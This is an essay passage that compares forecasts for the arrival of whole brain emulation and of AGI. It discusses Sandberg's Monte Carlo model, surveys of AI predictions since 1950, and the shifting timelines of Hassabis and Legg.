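The faster trend is failing for electrophysiology too. It implied that a billion-dollar project would have the necessary 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s in 2022, but in November 2026 the largest known AI data centres together supplied only about a tenth of that. For the 2033 date to hold, a million dollars would have to buy as much computing power as 4,500 LineShines. The slower trend puts the billion-dollar machine in 2049, which is still possible. Computers have a longer and smoother price record than anything else emulation needs, yet two ways of extending that record gave dates 23 and 35 years apart.

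Sufficient computing power has not led to an emulation either. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computers in 2008 could already handle fairly detailed models of a honey bee, with 950,000 neurons, and the sea slug *Aplysia*, with 20,000. They saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Eighteen years later, nobody has emulated a bee, a slug or a worm. The dates in their main forecast are still ahead. They wrote that if electrophysiological models are detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

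### Sandberg's model, one draw at a time

In 2014, Sandberg replaced single dates with a Monte Carlo model, in which a computer draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result and repeats the process many times. He ran 100,000 scenarios, each with six draws:

1. *Level of detail.* A bell curve centred near electrophysiology, with a spread of one level, determines how much computing power the emulation needs.
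2. *Budget.* The project has between $1 million and $1 billion for computing. A budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. *Hardware growth.* The program picks points at random from historical data on computer prices, with repeats allowed, and fits an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens.
4. *Start of research.* Serious work on scanning and interpreting whole brains begins in any of the next 30 years, with equal probability.
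5. *Scanning.* Success takes about ten years from that start, with a standard deviation of ten.
6. *Neuroscience.* The same start date applies, but the standard deviation is 30 years.

The emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Suppose one scenario needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s and has a budget of $100 million, so a dollar must buy 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which the hardware curve reaches in 2060. Research begins in 2025, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 38. The emulation then arrives in 2063, when the neuroscience is finished. If the program had drawn a slightly flatter hardware curve that reached the same price in 2066, hardware would have been last, even with the same scanning and neuroscience times.

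Whole brain emulation arrives before 2053 in a quarter of the successful scenarios, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three-quarters. It arrives before 2040 in only 2.4%. Sandberg also ran the model with older price data collected by the economist William Nordhaus, and with plain exponential growth in place of the S-curve.

| | Main data, S-curve | Nordhaus's data, S-curve | Plain exponential |
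|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | 0% |
| Hardware last to arrive | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | rarely |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | rarely |

The dates and the shares for what arrives last cover only scenarios in which an emulation arrives. In the second run, just over half of all scenarios never produce one, so without that restriction the median outcome would be "never". The exponential gives the latest dates, even though it never flattens, because it follows the long-run average and misses the faster growth after 2000.

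Between the first two runs, Sandberg changed only the data on computer prices, and hardware went from being the requirement most often met last to the second most often. The claim that emulation depends on hardware therefore rests on an assumption about how fast computers will improve, which the model cannot confirm.

The reversal is partly due to the shares excluding scenarios that end in failure. With the older data, many of the scenarios with the hardest hardware problems fail. If those failures are also attributed to hardware, it is the obstacle in about 65% of all scenarios in the first run and 67% in the second. But Sandberg's assumptions favour that result. In his model, hardware can fall short for ever, while neuroscience always succeeds eventually, because he assumes there is a way to turn a scan into a working model. He says he cannot estimate the chance that there isn't. He also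 describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, and advises taking its predictions "with a great deal of salt".

The model's hardware draws alone give a 90% range of about 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>46</sup> million instructions per second per dollar by 2100. The model also leaves out the cost of energy, though in some scenarios the first emulation would use more electricity than the world was producing.

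Sandberg points out that faster progress in hardware makes the forecast less certain. If the computers are ready early, the date depends mostly on scanning and neuroscience, which have no trend to extrapolate and are harder to predict. This weakens the claim that emulation is the predictable route, since its supporters hope the hardware trend will continue.

### Delays that end suddenly

If hardware is the last requirement for whole brain emulation to be met, a series of ever larger animal emulations gives people plenty of warning. Sandberg expects that if neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come while most people think the field has made no progress for decades and is no longer worth watching.

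Many of the rules needed to emulate a human brain may also apply to smaller brains, so a single missing rule, such as one for how synapses learn, can delay mouse and human emulations alike. By the time someone finds it, the necessary computers and scanners may already exist. The result could be a computing overhang, in which people can afford to run many copies at once. Worm models look more like this case than the gradual one, because they have lacked data and learning rules for decades while computing power was plentiful.

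Bostrom thought emulation would give clearer warning than AI. But *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises his argument as saying that the amount of warning depends on whether scanning, modelling or hardware is ready last. Microscopes and supercomputers are easy to notice, but they do not show how close the modelling is to being ready.

Sandberg estimates when scanning will be ready by comparing it with similar projects, but he doubts that anyone can do the same for the neuroscience needed to interpret a scan. Forecasters would first have to know what kind of problem interpretation is, and by then most of the work may be done.

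The omissions that Alstott complains of make forecasts too early. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three required technologies an 80% chance of being ready by 2050, independently of the others. The chance that all three are ready is 51%. If the forecaster has overlooked five more required technologies with the same odds, the chance that all eight are ready is 17%. Alstott argues that even rough forecasts could help researchers identify a likely bottleneck and start on it sooner.

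*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) considers whether emulation could arrive by 2063, and names tiny probes for collecting data from neurons as one of the two most uncertain factors. Sandberg's model has no separate date for such probes. They do not yet exist in a form that could record a whole mammalian brain.

### Dates and costs in 2026

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast for emulation. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer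 and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay the human emulation until the late 2090s.

His figure for a human brain assumes large savings, since he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices. The figure is for a generic brain, and he gives no date for a copy of a particular person.

Brain mapping has recently gone faster than forecasters expected in some ways and slower in others. PATHFINDER made proofreading much faster, but the zebrafish map was still unfinished in September. The American BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

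*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* broadly accepts Schons's dates. It estimates that a one-year scan of a human brain with improved light microscopes would require $1–2 billion in microscope parts and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Running the emulation on 20,000 H100s, at $2 an hour each, would cost $40,000 an hour. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

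### Predictions of AGI since 1950

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for much longer. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a usable date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years.

Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away sounds important but is too distant for the forecaster to be embarrassed if it proves wrong. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the popular suspicion that people predict AI for the end of their own lives.

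Armstrong and Sotala blame the task more than the experts. People become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody forecasting AGI had ever seen one built. They also distinguish "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis will be solved. AGI seemed even harder to predict, because nobody could state which insights were missing. They thought emulation was one of the few cases where someone had argued convincingly that only grind remained.

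That example now looks different, because Alpöge and Claude have proved the hypothesis. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten their proof to 76,000 lines. Armstrong and Sotala were right that the date of such a proof is hard to forecast. But the proof suggests that a company can sometimes gain insight by applying computing power, which makes an insight problem partly a matter of grind. Emulation, by contrast, now looks less like a matter of grind. Tracing neurons still is, but discovering which slow chemical processes a model needs may require insight.

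Experts now expect AGI much earlier than they did in 2022. That year, the combined forecast of AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. The technology could not plausibly have advanced by 13 years in one year, so the shift suggests that researchers had been very unsure of their forecasts.

### Hassabis and Legg

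Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has shortened his forecast even faster. At Davos in January 2026, he said AGI was five to ten years away, and at Stanford a few months later he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus (2026) quotes both in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. By October, Hassabis expected it within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he says in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

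The midpoint of Hassabis's forecast range moved from about 2033 to 2029 in nine months. He had not obviously relaxed his definition of AGI, which covers the full range of human cognitive abilities. At Davos, he had said that existing systems were "nowhere near" the originality this required. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, shares that strict definition and agreed with Hassabis's slower forecast, expecting no AGI this decade.

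Repeated changes in one direction suggest that the earlier forecasts were badly calibrated. Someone who expects to move the date closer next year should move it closer now. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) also reports that Hassabis acknowledged he meant some of his language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously. It says that in April he thought continual learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning were still missing.

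Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, has barely changed his forecast. In late 2011, he wrote on his blog that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, a Chinese article from 2023, traces the forecast to his reading of Ray Kurzweil in 2001. Legg accepted that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, and expected suitable methods to follow. By 2023, he thought that there was already enough computing power and that the first step was to train models on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

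Legg repeated the forecast in March 2024. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that it had looked wildly optimistic when most people thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if possible at all. He was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Legg's forecast applies to what he now calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do. Full AGI, which would include exceptional work such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports. That would put full AGI between about 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's definition is closer to full AGI, so his latest dates are now earlier than Legg's.

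Legg already used the lower threshold in 2023. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can. His proposed test is demanding. A system would have to pass a broad set of such tasks, and teams with full access to it would then have to search for months without finding a weakness. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done.

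Legg reached his date by extending trends in computing and data, the kind of method that Muehlhauser and Salamon considered better suited to emulation. The date was 17 years away when he made the forecast, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspiciously popular. His forecast is impressive so far, but it is weak evidence for the method, because with dozens of dates spread over a century, at least one was likely to look good in 2026, and the year he named has not yet arrived.

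### Which route surprised forecasters more

AGI has surprised people more than human emulation has, and in both directions. Early forecasters expected it too soon, while the experts of 2022 seem to have expected it too late. The evidence for the latter is how quickly forecast dates moved afterwards and what AI systems can now do, though nobody can settle this until AGI arrives. Forecasts for human emulation have stayed roughly the same: before 2050 in the 2008 roadmap, 2064 in Sandberg's main run and the late 2040s in Schons's forecast.

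None of these forecasts for a human emulation has come due, so their steady dates may still be wrong. Schons's date is a little over twenty years away, and unsuccessful AI forecasts used to cluster at about that distance. Most of the milestones that have come due were disappointing. Computers became large enough to emulate small animals, and later to run human-sized networks of simple neurons, but the emulations did not follow. The Human Brain Project also ended its decade far from its original aim. The main good surprise was that tracing neurons became cheaper.

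Funding explains part of the difference. Forecasts based on the price of computing did not include how much more companies would spend on it. Sandberg's largest budget for an emulation was $1 billion, whereas AI companies now build data centres that cost many times as much. Brain emulation received no comparable investment. Spending on computing also helped AGI more directly, because it made existing methods more useful and paid for experiments with new ones. Emulation also needed biological measurements, such as those of a worm's synapses, which extra chips could not provide.

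The two routes also combine their requirements differently. An emulation has to wait for the slowest of its necessary technologies, so anything a forecaster overlooks can only delay it. AGI may have several workable designs, and it arrives with the first one that somebody completes:

*T*<sub>AGI</sub> = min(*T*<sub>design 1</sub>, *T*<sub>design 2</sub>, …).

A design that the forecaster has overlooked can only make this date earlier. Armstrong and Sotala noted that AGI would be easier to predict if several insights could each lead to it, but said that assuming so would require good grounds. The success of large transformers, which few people expected in 2012, gives some grounds for that assumption. But each design still needs all its own parts, and the early forecasts were too optimistic possibly because forecasters overlooked some of them.

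Emulation is more predictable than AGI in that forecasters can rule out early dates. Sandberg thought in 2014 that emulation before 2030 was very unlikely, and he will almost certainly be right, because nobody has the instruments needed to scan a human brain by then or the rules for turning the scan into a working simulation. Nobody could rule out AGI by 2030 with similar confidence, since a new training method might need only equipment that companies already own.

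Even this advantage may not last once AGI exists. The 2026 memo estimates that sufficiently advanced AI, with roughly $10 billion of equipment, could produce a human emulation in about six months if nearly everything went right, but would more likely take over a year. Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process so much, because emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If the memo and Hassabis's latest date are both right, a human emulation could arrive in the early 2030s, well over a decade before Schons expects one, so forecasting emulation now requires forecasting AGI first.
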